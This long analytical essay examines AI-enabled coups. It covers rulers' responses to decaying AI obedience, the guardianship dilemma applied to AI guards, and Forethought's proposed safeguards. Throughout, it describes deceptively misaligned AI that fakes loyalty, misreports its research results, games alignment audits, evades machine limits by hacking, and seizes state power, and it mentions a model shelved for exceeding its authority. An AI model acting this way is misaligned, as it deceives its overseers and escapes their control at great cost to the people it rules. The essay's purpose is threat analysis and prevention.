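Caplan thinks communist regimes change mainly because their leaders lose faith after seeing how people live abroad. A regime run by the AI regent would have no human leader to lose faith. But Caplan also thinks that a regime which shuts out foreign ideas to keep its leaders loyal falls behind its neighbours, until they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A regent that kept the founder's economic plan for 50 years could fail in the same way. The founder could let the regent change the plan, but he would have to decide before he died how much it could change,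 without knowing what conditions it would face.

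## What rulers would do as AI obedience decays

A ruler can respond to failing obedience only if he learns of it, and he may have to learn of it from the AI itself. If a single system guards his residence, sorts his intelligence reports and checks other systems for drift, he cannot judge its loyalty from its own reports, because it will report that it is loyal whether it is or not.

### Decay that a ruler sees, suspects or misses

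Decay in obedience is easiest to see when a machine refuses an order in front of witnesses. The ruler, his officers, his subjects and the foreign embassies then all know he has a problem, and he has to choose a response while the others decide whether to abandon him.

A ruler would usually have only grounds for suspicion, such as an odd report or a failed drill. Suppose that 2 per cent of guard systems turn disloyal each year, and that an independent test catches 90 per cent of the disloyal ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the loyal ones. If the test flags his system, the chance that it is disloyal is about 27 per cent. Scrapping it would probably be a mistake, but few rulers would feel safe keeping it. If the guard system ran the test on itself, and a disloyal system always passed, a pass would leave the chance of disloyalty at about 2 per cent, where it started.

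The ruler may also miss the decay while others notice it. An engineer might find that the guard ignores a certain kind of order, or an officer might give it a command by mistake and see it obey. Either could keep this from the ruler, since the discovery may be worth more to his rivals than he would pay for it, and reporting it could put the engineer under suspicion.

Human guards cause similar trouble. Rulers who distrust their generals often create extra intelligence services to check the generals' reports, but this does not always help. Quarrels between Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and his military left him with a poor picture of the threat before the Six-Day War of 1967.

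A ruler who knows he is in trouble can share power with his officers or offer reforms. If he never notices his AIs' obedience decaying, only precautions can help, and he has to take them while everything still seems to work and they look like a waste.

### A guard strong enough to replace him

Political scientists call the human version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) disputes the usual conclusion that a ruler facing a greater outside threat has to arm his guards more and fear them more. It argues that this conclusion ignores what the guards would face after a coup.

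In the model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, after which an outside threat arrives, which may be an invasion or a rebellion. A loyal general who defeats the threat keeps his privileges, while a general who has taken power and defeats it gets everything a ruler has. Anyone who loses to it gets nothing. In every fight, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, and a general's strength is his troops multiplied by his competence.

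For example, suppose that ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present privileges are worth 0.4, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.2 whether or not it works. His forces are four times as strong as the ruler's own defences, so a coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the strength of the outside threat on a scale where the ruler's defences are 1.

| Outside threat | General's chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
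|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The general attempts a coup when the threat is small and stays loyal when it is large, because he doesn't want to seize a state he will probably lose. A ruler who knows how large the threat is can therefore prevent every coup. He picks the most competent general he can find from a group that does well under his rule and, if that isn't enough, gives the general fewer troops. Sometimes this leaves the army too weak to meet the threat.

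In the model, coups happen only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler doesn't. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small gives the general just enough troops for a small one. The general stays loyal, but the army is badly unprepared if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large gives the general more troops, though still fewer than a large threat requires. If the threat then turns out to be small, the general uses the troops to overthrow the ruler.

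### Where the model fits an AI guard

McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would seize power if success were certain. An AI system that has lost track of its instructions has no such ambition, so neither privileges nor fear of an invasion will keep it loyal. Of the ruler's tools in the model, only the limit on troops still works, because a faulty system can do less harm with ten armed machines than with ten thousand.

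The model fits a deceptively misaligned AI much better. Such an AI would have to consider whether it could remove the ruler and then survive his enemies, who might bomb its data centres. A hostile neighbour could therefore keep it obedient for years, and it could stop obeying once that neighbour was defeated. The model also fits the people who can retrain or redirect the guard, since they may well want the ruler's job.

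A ruler with an AI guard would know less than the ruler in the model, who knows how competent his general is, how much the general gains from the regime and what he would lose in a coup. A ruler with an AI guard may not know what the guard is trying to do or, if the guard writes his intelligence reports, how large the threat is.

The ruler's private defences may also fail. In the model, they are separate from the general's army, but the same AI might run both. In the example above, a coup would then always succeed, instead of 80 per cent of the time, and the outside threat would have to be 8 instead of 4 to keep the guard loyal.

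McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dictator does better with an able general and a smaller army, because competence costs him nothing while troops are expensive. Many other scholars think dictators choose incompetent officers because they are safer. By McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning, a ruler should run the most capable AI model available on few machines. But this holds only if a more capable model is no less obedient. The model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 was better at complex tasks but also more likely to exceed its authority. A capable system might also get around the limit on its machines by hacking into someone else's.

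Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can betray a ruler without trying to replace him, by failing to stop an uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler. An AI that its makers trained not to fire on civilians could also let an uprising topple a ruler, even if it had no ambition to rule.

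### Bringing people back

A ruler's most direct response to an unreliable AI guard is to put human officers beside it. People and AI systems fail for different reasons, so the machines might carry out an order that the officers refused, and might not join a plot by the officers. Neither could overthrow the ruler alone without getting past the other.

Officers want something in return for their support. Hosni Mubarak, who ruled Egypt from 1981 to 2011, gave his military better economic opportunities than civilians had and let it run profitable businesses, including one that made Jeep Wranglers. When crowds filled the centre of Cairo in 2011, the army did not keep him in power. The privileges had protected him from a successful coup for three decades, but they had not created the kind of loyalty that Paine has in mind.

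A ruler who brings people back after years of relying on AI would be in a worse position than Mubarak. The officers would know why he had called them, and would probably ask for something he couldn't take back, such as shared control of the system that restarts the guards. They could wait for the next failure if he refused, and if he agreed, he would become what Svolik calls a contested autocrat, whose allies can still remove him.

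He would also need people who could do the work. An officer who last commanded troops eight years ago may be slow to learn which roads the rebels use, and there may be no younger officers. This response suits a ruler who notices the decay early, while he still has experienced people and can present their return as a promotion. He would probably start with people who had much to lose if he fell, as Saddam Hussein did when he drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security services.

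### Setting AI systems against one another

Rulers who don't trust their army often build a second force, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. Scholars call this counterbalancing, and the political scientist James Quinlivan described it in Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria in a 1999 study of coup-proofing. A ruler could likewise order two AI systems to stop each other from seizing power.

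The formula from the guardianship model shows why this might work. If the ruler splits the general's force of 4 into two forces of 2, a rebellious half has to fight both the other half and the ruler's own defences, so a rebellion's chance of success falls from 80 to 40 per cent. With the payoffs in the example, the commander of either half would stay loyal however small the outside threat was.

This calculation assumes that the other half fights back, and evidence on human forces suggests that it often does. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

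Counterbalancing can also cause coups. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) argues that the regular army's resentment of its new rivals can provoke further attempts. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* summarises an earlier paper, which found that counterbalancing often provoked coup attempts in this way, though these were more likely to fail. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who has researched the same question, was unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups.

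AI systems probably wouldn't resent a rival, which removes one of the main drawbacks of using rival guards, but the people who run them still might. If the interior ministry's guard system has to share the palace with the army's, the minister may see that he is losing the ruler's trust and act before he loses his post.

An AI has no career that a rival's coup would threaten, so it would resist one only if somebody had built it to. That instruction is simple to write, but it fails if the AI shares the defect that led the rival system to disobey. Using systems from different makers would help somewhat, though capable models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes.

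Each system would also have to judge whether the other had turned against the ruler. If each made one false accusation every thousand days, he would face about 15 of them in 20 years. Any of these could start a battle in his capital unless a person had to approve the first shot. That person could then hold back a real defence. A ruler would accept these risks if he feared a sudden takeover by his guard more than he feared confusion. Rival systems can stop a disloyal guard even if nobody has noticed that its obedience had decayed, which bringing back human officers cannot do.

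### Delegating less, and freezing what remains

A ruler might keep the AI but give it less to do. He could take away its weapons, let it recommend arrests but not make them, or confine it to customs and taxes. States have long limited their armies for similar reasons, and a few, including Costa Rica, Kiribati and Samoa, have no military.

Taking power from a human guard can be dangerous. Milton Obote, the president of Uganda, came to fear General Idi Amin and tried to reduce his influence, but Amin kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. A deceptively misaligned AI might also react to losing its weapons, though a faulty one wouldn't. A ruler who suspected deception would therefore have to disarm the system before it learned of his plan, which is difficult if it reads his messages.

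When a ruler takes work away from AIs, he also has to decide whether anyone else will do it. If people do it, he depends on them again, and if nobody does, he loses some control of the country. He would therefore delegate less to AIs when his enemies were weak or the work was dispensable. Delegating less would be hardest during an insurgency, when he most needed the machines.

If updates made the AI less obedient, a ruler could stop updating it and keep the version he trusted, accepting that it would go out of date. The Ottoman sultan Abdülhamid II did something similar with his navy, which had helped to depose his uncle in 1876. He left most of his warships idle in Istanbul for much of the next two decades, partly because he distrusted their officers and partly because money was short. When war with Greece began in 1897, few of the ships were fit to fight.

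In the guardianship model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat and must choose between safety from his army and safety from outside enemies always chooses safety from his army. By that logic, a ruler would freeze his guard system even if his neighbours' AI kept improving. But he might freeze only the guard and keep updating the systems that design weapons and break codes. This would work only if those systems, which would soon be far more capable than the guard, never had a reason to attack it. A small state protected by a great power could freeze more of its systems than a state with hostile neighbours could, but its protector would then gain some of the influence its own officers had lost.

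### Removing rivals while the machines still obey

A ruler who expects his AI to become less obedient may decide to use it while he can. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, studied when dictators remove powerful officers. A purge when the danger of a coup is high can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, though the usual view is that dictators purge at such times. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

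Sudduth argues that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. Suppose a ruler's officers have a 10 per cent chance of removing him now, and that their chance would recover to 40 per cent if he left them alone. They will accept any purge that leaves them at least a 10 per cent chance later, because that is no worse than striking now. The ruler can therefore cut their later chance from 40 to 10 per cent without provoking a coup. If their chance is instead 40 per cent now and will fall to 30 per cent, they do better to strike at once, even if he has purged nobody.

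Officers are often at their weakest just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new leader, so anyone who opposes him expects to fight alone. After Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join, and the regime executed the leaders.

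To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military and security chiefs by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule. In 303 of those years, the victims included officers purged for something other than closeness to the previous leader. Sudduth reports strong support for the argument. For lack of information, the data leave out North Korea and East Germany, which are among the states most like the one an AI-enabled usurper might build.

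Decay in AI obedience would recreate the situation in Sudduth's model. The officers are weak while the machines obey but will grow stronger as obedience decays, so they have reason to wait and the ruler has reason to purge them before they gain strength. He could also purge more people than past dictators could this early in their rule. Sudduth notes that a large violent purge requires complete control of the secret police or something similar, which a new leader normally lacks. An AI police force would give him that control in his first week.

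A ruler would probably purge his own friends first. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, find that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, who have more power and better connections. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that prison was the most common method in data on 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Prison keeps a rival from plotting and is less likely than execution to make his allies retaliate. A ruler whose machines could stop any retaliation would have less reason to choose prison over execution.

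Purges may also frighten the public. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers could deter later unrest by showing that the regime can find and defeat powerful opponents. Purges bring danger from abroad as well as at home. Sudduth (2026) argues in *Double-Edged Swords* that a leader who fires his top generals may be clearing the way for a war or undermining his own military.

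A purge makes a ruler who depends on AI safer only while the AI obeys him. If it stopped obeying in his eighth year, he would need the officers he removed in his first.

### Giving ground to the public

A ruler who can no longer count on force against crowds may try to prevent them from forming. Lower taxes or higher pensions might work if people believe they will last. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem of credibility to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. When revolution threatened, the elites could promise to share more of their wealth, but everyone knew they could break the promise once the crowds had gone home. The vote was much harder to take away, so extending it made the promise credible.

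A ruler might lose more power from a short failure of AI obedience than from a permanent one. If his subjects expect next year's model to obey him, they will treat a pension increase as a bribe that he will soon withdraw, and they will hold out for something more lasting, such as independent courts or control of the police. If they think he will never have obedient AI again, they can expect him to keep paying because he will still be afraid of them.

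A ruler might offer to have AI systems enforce a reform against him, but few people would trust the offer after his own systems had failed publicly.

The reform could also turn his remaining officers against him. McMahon and Slantchev discuss a theory that armies overthrow new democracies because an elected government needs less repression and cannot promise to keep paying for it. They find this unconvincing because nobody can disband an army overnight, so it stays dangerous enough to be worth paying. An elected government could switch off an AI police force in an afternoon if the force obeyed, so the officials who run it would have a stronger motive to block reform than soldiers had.

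Concessions also require an organisation that can accept them on the public's behalf. If AI has spent ten years breaking up unions, parties and churches, there may be none left that can send the crowds home in return for a new law. A ruler is most likely to make concessions if such organisations still exist and the public is the main threat to him, because concessions do little to stop a plot in his own ministry.

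### Leaving the AI in charge

A ruler may also do nothing, and accept more of the AI's recommendations each year because checking them is tiring and they usually seem right. Eventually he would be approving decisions he doesn't understand, and it would be hard for anyone to tell whether the AI still obeyed him.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are especially vulnerable to an AI takeover, because an AI could gain control by winning the trust of one suspicious man, without having to escape from a laboratory. His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard, and so gave him much of the real power. According to CleanTechnica (2024), Harari warns that a paranoid dictator might give a fallible AI unlimited power, including the power to launch nuclear strikes.

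Harari thinks democracies are safer because their information and decisions pass through many hands. Barcelona City Council's review of his book *Nexus* lists legislatures, courts, the press and universities among the bodies that keep one another in check, whereas totalitarian regimes concentrate information. An AI that misled a president would still have to mislead judges and journalists. Harari also points out that a ruler can't send an AI to the gulag, so the dictator's usual means of control would not work on it.

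There is a good case that rulers wouldn't need to frighten AI subordinates into obeying. They need the gulag because human subordinates have ambitions, families and friends in rival factions, and an AI might have none of these. Forethought expects that somebody could build an AI workforce more loyal than any human staff. Sejanus wanted power for himself, but an AI guard that wanted nothing could control everything a ruler heard and still tell him the truth.

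Harari himself once stressed how AI might help dictators. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted by Democracy Digest, he wrote that the most frightening effect of AI might be on the relative efficiency of democracies and dictatorships. He argued that democracies had usually done better in the late twentieth century because they processed information far better, and that AI could remove that advantage. The two arguments are compatible, because a system that gathers all the information in one place may make a dictatorship both more efficient and easier to capture.

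Which side is right depends on how often AI systems turn disloyal and how soon somebody would find out. The case for loyal AI concerns how often they turn, and Harari's argument is strongest on how soon it would be discovered. Even if AI guards were disloyal far less often than human ones, a ruler with a single source of information could stay deceived for much longer. Tiberius eventually had Sejanus killed. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had sent him a warning by a trusted slave, and he had another officer, Macro, ready to take over the guard. A ruler whose only messenger and only guard were the same AI system would have no other way to receive a warning and no one to replace the guard.

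The argument depends on how many independent sources of information a ruler has, so it doesn't divide democracies neatly from dictatorships. A junta with three quarrelling intelligence services might catch a disloyal AI that a democracy would miss if all its ministries used the same AI. But a dictator who took power to be free of other people has probably removed those sources himself.

### Whose leverage grows, and when rule becomes more violent

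People regain leverage over a ruler when he needs something from them that they can refuse. The clearest cases are when he brings back human officers, who can demand a share of control over the machines, or grants reforms that he can't easily reverse. Delegating less to AI gives people less leverage than this, though clerks and policemen can slow down the work they take over from it. Using rival AI systems gives leverage only to the few people who build and run them, and leaving everything to one AI gives the public none.

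A ruler who expects his AI to become less obedient could be more brutal while it still obeys him perfectly. If he thought it would obey him forever, he could leave a popular general in place and act only if the general rebelled. If he expects it to obey for only three years, he has reason to arrest the general now, along with anyone who might lead a protest in the fourth year.

Doubts among his rivals could have the same effect. If officers suspect that the machines would no longer fire, the ruler may stage a confrontation to prove that they still would. Under the guardianship model, a guard or an officer corps that stays loyal because of a foreign enemy may turn on him once the enemy has gone, so he may also prefer to prolong a conflict. Unreliable machines would also kill some people nobody had ordered them to kill.

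The violent responses come early and make the peaceful ones harder. A ruler who jails his most capable officers and breaks up every independent organisation in his first two years will later have no officers to call back and no organisations to bargain with. Keeping some capable officers he doesn't yet need raises the risk of a coup in those years, when rivals have most reason to test him. He has to choose before he has any record of how long his AI will obey.

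## What happens if power is seized and then lost

An AI-enabled coup could be dangerous even if the AI did not obey the usurper long enough for him to rule for years. If it stopped obeying him after eight months, he would last about as long as Damiba did in Burkina Faso. That is long enough to jail a parliament, and the people he took the state from would not necessarily get it back when he fell.

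### When the AI takes the state for itself

Forethought argues that AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not anyone learns to align AI. If people do learn, someone could align AI to himself. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned AI, and the coup might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Forethought adds that a plotter is less likely to use AI that is obviously misaligned.

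Suppose a plotter can choose among a hundred AI systems, of which 70 would obey him, 20 are obviously misaligned and 10 are deceptively misaligned. If he rejects the 20 and picks at random from the rest, his chance of choosing a misaligned system falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent, but any misaligned system he chooses will be one that has already fooled him.

Visible unreliability may therefore prevent some coups. The head of a company whose tests showed that a new model hid what it had done, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, would probably wait for a better model before attempting a coup, but unreliability he didn't know about would not deter him.

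How long a deceptively misaligned AI would let the person who seized power rule depends on what it still needs people for. If it relies on human engineers for electricity and spare parts, it might obey him for years while robots learn to do their work. It might also keep him because foreign governments would sign treaties with a president but attack a country they knew an AI ruled. Several years of obedience would therefore be weak evidence of its loyalty.

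### What it proves when the AI hands the state over

On LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter on Forethought's post argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. The argument assumes that rule by a human usurper would be a tenth as bad as rule by AI. Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of it and prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30 per cent would then expect to lose 30 per cent of the future's value without a coup and only 10 per cent with one.

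Finnveden, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, accepted part of this. He agreed that an AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. He also wrote that it "seems like alignment is working" if the AI hands power to the plotter.

But he doubted that the coup itself would do much to prevent an AI takeover. A plotter has to trust his AI to seize power, and he can't easily have people oversee it, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could therefore easily keep control of the state. If the AI hands control to him instead, alignment was probably already going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

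This objection can reverse the result of the calculation. Suppose that in 70 of a hundred possible futures the AI is aligned, and in the other 30 it is deceptively misaligned and takes over whether or not there is a coup. A coup in all of them destroys a tenth of the value in the 70 and prevents none of the 30 takeovers, so the expected loss rises from 30 to 37 per cent. The average chance of an AI takeover is well above the 10 per cent of value that a coup destroys, but the coup changes the outcome only in the futures where the AI is safe.

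Another commenter doubted that the handover was good evidence, since misaligned AI might still find the leader useful. The strength of this objection depends on how often a deceptive AI would hand over the state. Suppose that the chance of deception is 30 per cent before the coup, and that an aligned AI hands over the state 95 per cent of the time. If a deceptive AI would do so only 20 per cent of the time, a handover cuts the chance of deception to about 8 per cent. If it would do so 90 per cent of the time, a handover cuts the chance only to about 29 per cent.

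A handover is strong evidence of obedience only if the AI could have ruled without the leader. An AI that could already run the army, the power stations and the country's diplomacy would have had little reason to fake obedience. A plotter who seizes power early, with AI just capable enough to take a capital, learns much less from a handover, because a deceptive AI would still need him.

The same commenter thought the coup would be stronger evidence that the country had neglected basic alignment work. Almost nobody wants such a coup, and there are practical ways to make one harder, including better information security and audits of AI models for hidden goals, so a country that had neglected these had probably neglected alignment too. If this raises the chance that the AI is deceptive from 30 to 50 per cent before the handover, and a deceptive AI would hand over the state 90 per cent of the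 time, the chance is still about 49 per cent afterwards. This seems the strongest point in the exchange for anyone judging the new regime from outside.

The commenter also expected reckless competition between countries to continue after the coup. Finnveden replied that AI able to carry out a coup would already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably end that competition. He added that a leader who had overthrown his own government would probably be willing to do so. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close.

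He also conceded that the dispute is partly about definitions. If the AI is using the leader for now and is almost certain to end up in control, one can call the result a human takeover or an AI takeover. If it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover remains likely afterwards. Counting it as an AI takeover preserves his original claim, but only by excluding the cases that worried the other commenter.

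### Who governs next

The old order is most likely to return if the ruler falls soon, while people still know how to run it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a military coup in Ghana after which dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. The officers needed other people to make the country work, and those people had stopped cooperating. Davidson thinks very powerful AI could weaken this check by replacing those people. If the AI then stopped working for the ruler, the check would return, provided the people he had replaced were still alive, free and able to do their old jobs. Most of them would be after two weeks, but many might not be after ten years.

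If the machines still work but no longer obey the ruler, a further coup is more likely. Whoever finds out how to redirect them gains an army without having to recruit anyone. A plotter might not even need the machines to follow him. Davidson says that plotters often call the senior officers together and announce that all of them have agreed to a coup, and nobody objects. An officer might succeed this way just by proving to the meeting that the machines guarding the ruler would no longer defend him.

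Civil war becomes likely when several people each control part of the armed forces, and robots that never change sides could prolong it. A ruler might buy robots from three suppliers so that a single fault can't disable them all, but this could also help to start a civil war. If he loses control of one supplier's robots, the country may have three armed forces and no commander whom they all accept.

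The AI is most likely to end up ruling if it is deceptively misaligned and the ruler has replaced most of the people who could have stopped it. The public might not notice, since he could go on appearing on television and signing decrees that the AI had written.

Finally, the ruler may keep power long enough to make his AI reliable. Suppose that each year he has a 50 per cent chance of falling and a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem. About one such ruler in six would solve it before he fell. If his yearly risk of falling were 20 per cent, the upper end of the figures for military dictators, the share would be one in three. Once his AI was reliable, his grip could strengthen gradually over the following decades. So even if every usurper began with AI that he could trust only for a short time, some might never lose power. The main obstacle is that a ruler would probably need AI to do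 much of the research, and a deceptively misaligned system could falsely report that the work had succeeded.

People can still change what follows a restoration or a further coup, and even a civil war usually ends with some human government. The deaths are permanent, but later generations can repair the institutions. They may be unable to undo rule by AI, or the rule of a man whose AI no longer fails. How reassuring a ruler's fall would be therefore depends on its cause. If his AI guards grow confused, his subjects may get another chance, but if the guards were deceptive from the start, his fall could lead to permanent rule by AI.

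It is unclear which of the two irreversible endings is worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems are on average nicer than people. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and experience during a lifetime still rewards many of its subtler forms, while today's AI systems are, according to the essay, humble, cooperative and kind. The comparison is weaker after a coup because the AI would not be typical. It would have helped to overthrow a government and then deceived the man it was helping. A kind AI would more likely have refused his first order or returned power to parliament.

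### Would the prospect of losing power deter a plotter?

People who expect to lose power might not seize it. Forethought relies on a similar idea when it suggests that leaders might contemplate a seizure only if they have a clear opportunity. A seizure that would end in the leader's overthrow and execution within months is a poor opportunity.

Suppose an officer values ruling at 10 a year and his present post at 1 a year, and expects to keep the post for 20 years. If he attempts a coup and fails, or succeeds and later falls, he gets nothing from then on. He believes he has an even chance of seizing power and that his AI would keep him there for three years. The coup is worth 15 to him and keeping his post is worth 20, so he doesn't act. The table shows what happens if one of his beliefs changes.

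| What the officer believes | Value of staying | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| He has an even chance and would rule for three years | 20 | 15 |
| His chance of seizing power is 80 per cent | 20 | 24 |
| A rival will remove him in five years anyway | 5 | 15 |
| He has a one-in-four chance of fixing the AI and ruling for 20 years | 20 | 36 |

A plotter's overconfidence is hard to correct, because he can discuss his chances only with people already in the plot, and perhaps with an AI adviser. A reply in the discussion of Forethought's post suggested that misaligned AI might offer greedy people more power to increase its own influence, and compared this to the way the conquistadors divided their opponents. Such an AI would have a strong incentive to overstate the plotter's chances of success.

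In the same discussion, one commenter imagined leaders who feared an AI-enabled coup and put their own allies in charge of AI companies to prevent it. Another replied that this was itself a coup, carried out before someone else's. A further reply advised against the strategy because only one small group can win, the chance of being in it is tiny, and allies can turn on one another. This is good advice for most people, but it may not persuade a general who has just learned that the president's new robots will replace his troops. Staying put is already worth less to him than it was, as in the third row of the table.

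The chance of fixing the AI later has the largest effect in the example, even though it is only one in four. Twenty years of rule are worth so much more to the officer than three that he would attempt the coup even if that chance were about one in seventeen. A plotter who knows that AI has improved quickly might easily believe his odds are better than that.

The history of coups gives little evidence that the risk of losing power later deters plotters. About half of the recorded attempts failed, and many of the officers who succeeded lost power within a few years, yet others kept trying. Plotters often lack detailed plans for using power, which suggests that many don't think far ahead. Acting on poor odds can also be rational, as in Sudduth's model, if an officer expects his chances to be worse next year.

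These records may understate deterrence, since they include attempts but not abandoned plots. Deterrence may partly explain why military coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel are very much opposed to breaking the law and strongly expect their colleagues to feel the same, so a president would find it very hard to get their help. Obedient machines would remove that expectation, which gives a plotter reason to fear immediate failure rather than a loss of power years later.

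A usurper who loses power may not lose everything. Damiba went to Togo after he lost power, and a company chief might expect to negotiate a comfortable exile while he still had some machines. If the officer in the first row thought that losing power after three years would leave him with a pension as good as his present salary for the remaining 17 years, the coup would be worth 23.5 and he would attempt it.

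### Safeguards that must be ready beforehand

If plotters will seize power even when they are likely to lose it afterwards, safeguards must be in place before they act. A seizure may last only a few days, which is too short to audit a model, pass a law or find a second supplier. Forethought wants the safeguards it proposes in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and thinks preparation has to start now.

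Several of its recommendations would take effect before anyone openly tries to seize power. Independent auditors would check AI models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. Companies would need information security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering with a model. Developers would disclose what their systems can do and how they are using their computing power, and would share advanced capabilities with several independent bodies so that no small group had sole access to them. These measures matter most against a company head who plants a secret loyalty in a model.

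Safeguards against a head of state who openly commands military AI have to be built into the AI and into the law. Forethought wants to limit how much military AI one person may direct and to have armies buy it from several suppliers. Davidson warned Filan that current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. A legislature would have to change the law before the army buys such robots, because afterwards it would be trying to restrain a leader who already had an obedient force.

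The same leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove others by himself, such as government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. A supplier that could cut off a government's AI might even stop a coup after it had started, but only if the computers running the AI and the company's staff were both out of the usurper's reach. Forethought also thinks that even powerful leaders have reason to agree to safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup.

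One question in the discussion of the report was whether preventing human coups might make an AI takeover more likely. According to the reply that compared AI with the conquistadors, it usually wouldn't. A person attempting a takeover might train AI to game alignment audits, put one company's systems into the army, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Audits, guardrails and security against tampering would therefore reduce both dangers. The reply expressed less confidence about transparency. It also included a guess that a single national AI project would make a human takeover more likely and misalignment less likely, so a government choosing one would have to decide which danger it feared more.

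One commenter suggested that companies could make purely compliant versions of their models only when a particular safety test needed them, then delete them. This would cost little and give thieves less time to steal one. Another commenter worried that hackers might impersonate a trusted person or secretly alter the training code. That risk is a reason not to rely on limiting access to a few trustworthy people.

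Safeguards that rely on a usurper losing power take effect only after he has done harm, and he may do the most harm in his first months. Preparing for his fall could still influence what follows. A state could keep copies of its tax and property registers abroad and make sure that some officials could still run the power grid and pay salaries without AI. These preparations would make a restoration easier, but they would matter little if the AI had taken the state for itself.

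A method that helps AI remember its instructions for years, or keep its goals through retraining, would extend a usurper's rule if the AI obeyed him, but it would make a coup harder if the AI obeyed the law and refused to help him. Developers therefore have reason to settle whom military and government AI obeys before they make its obedience last longer.
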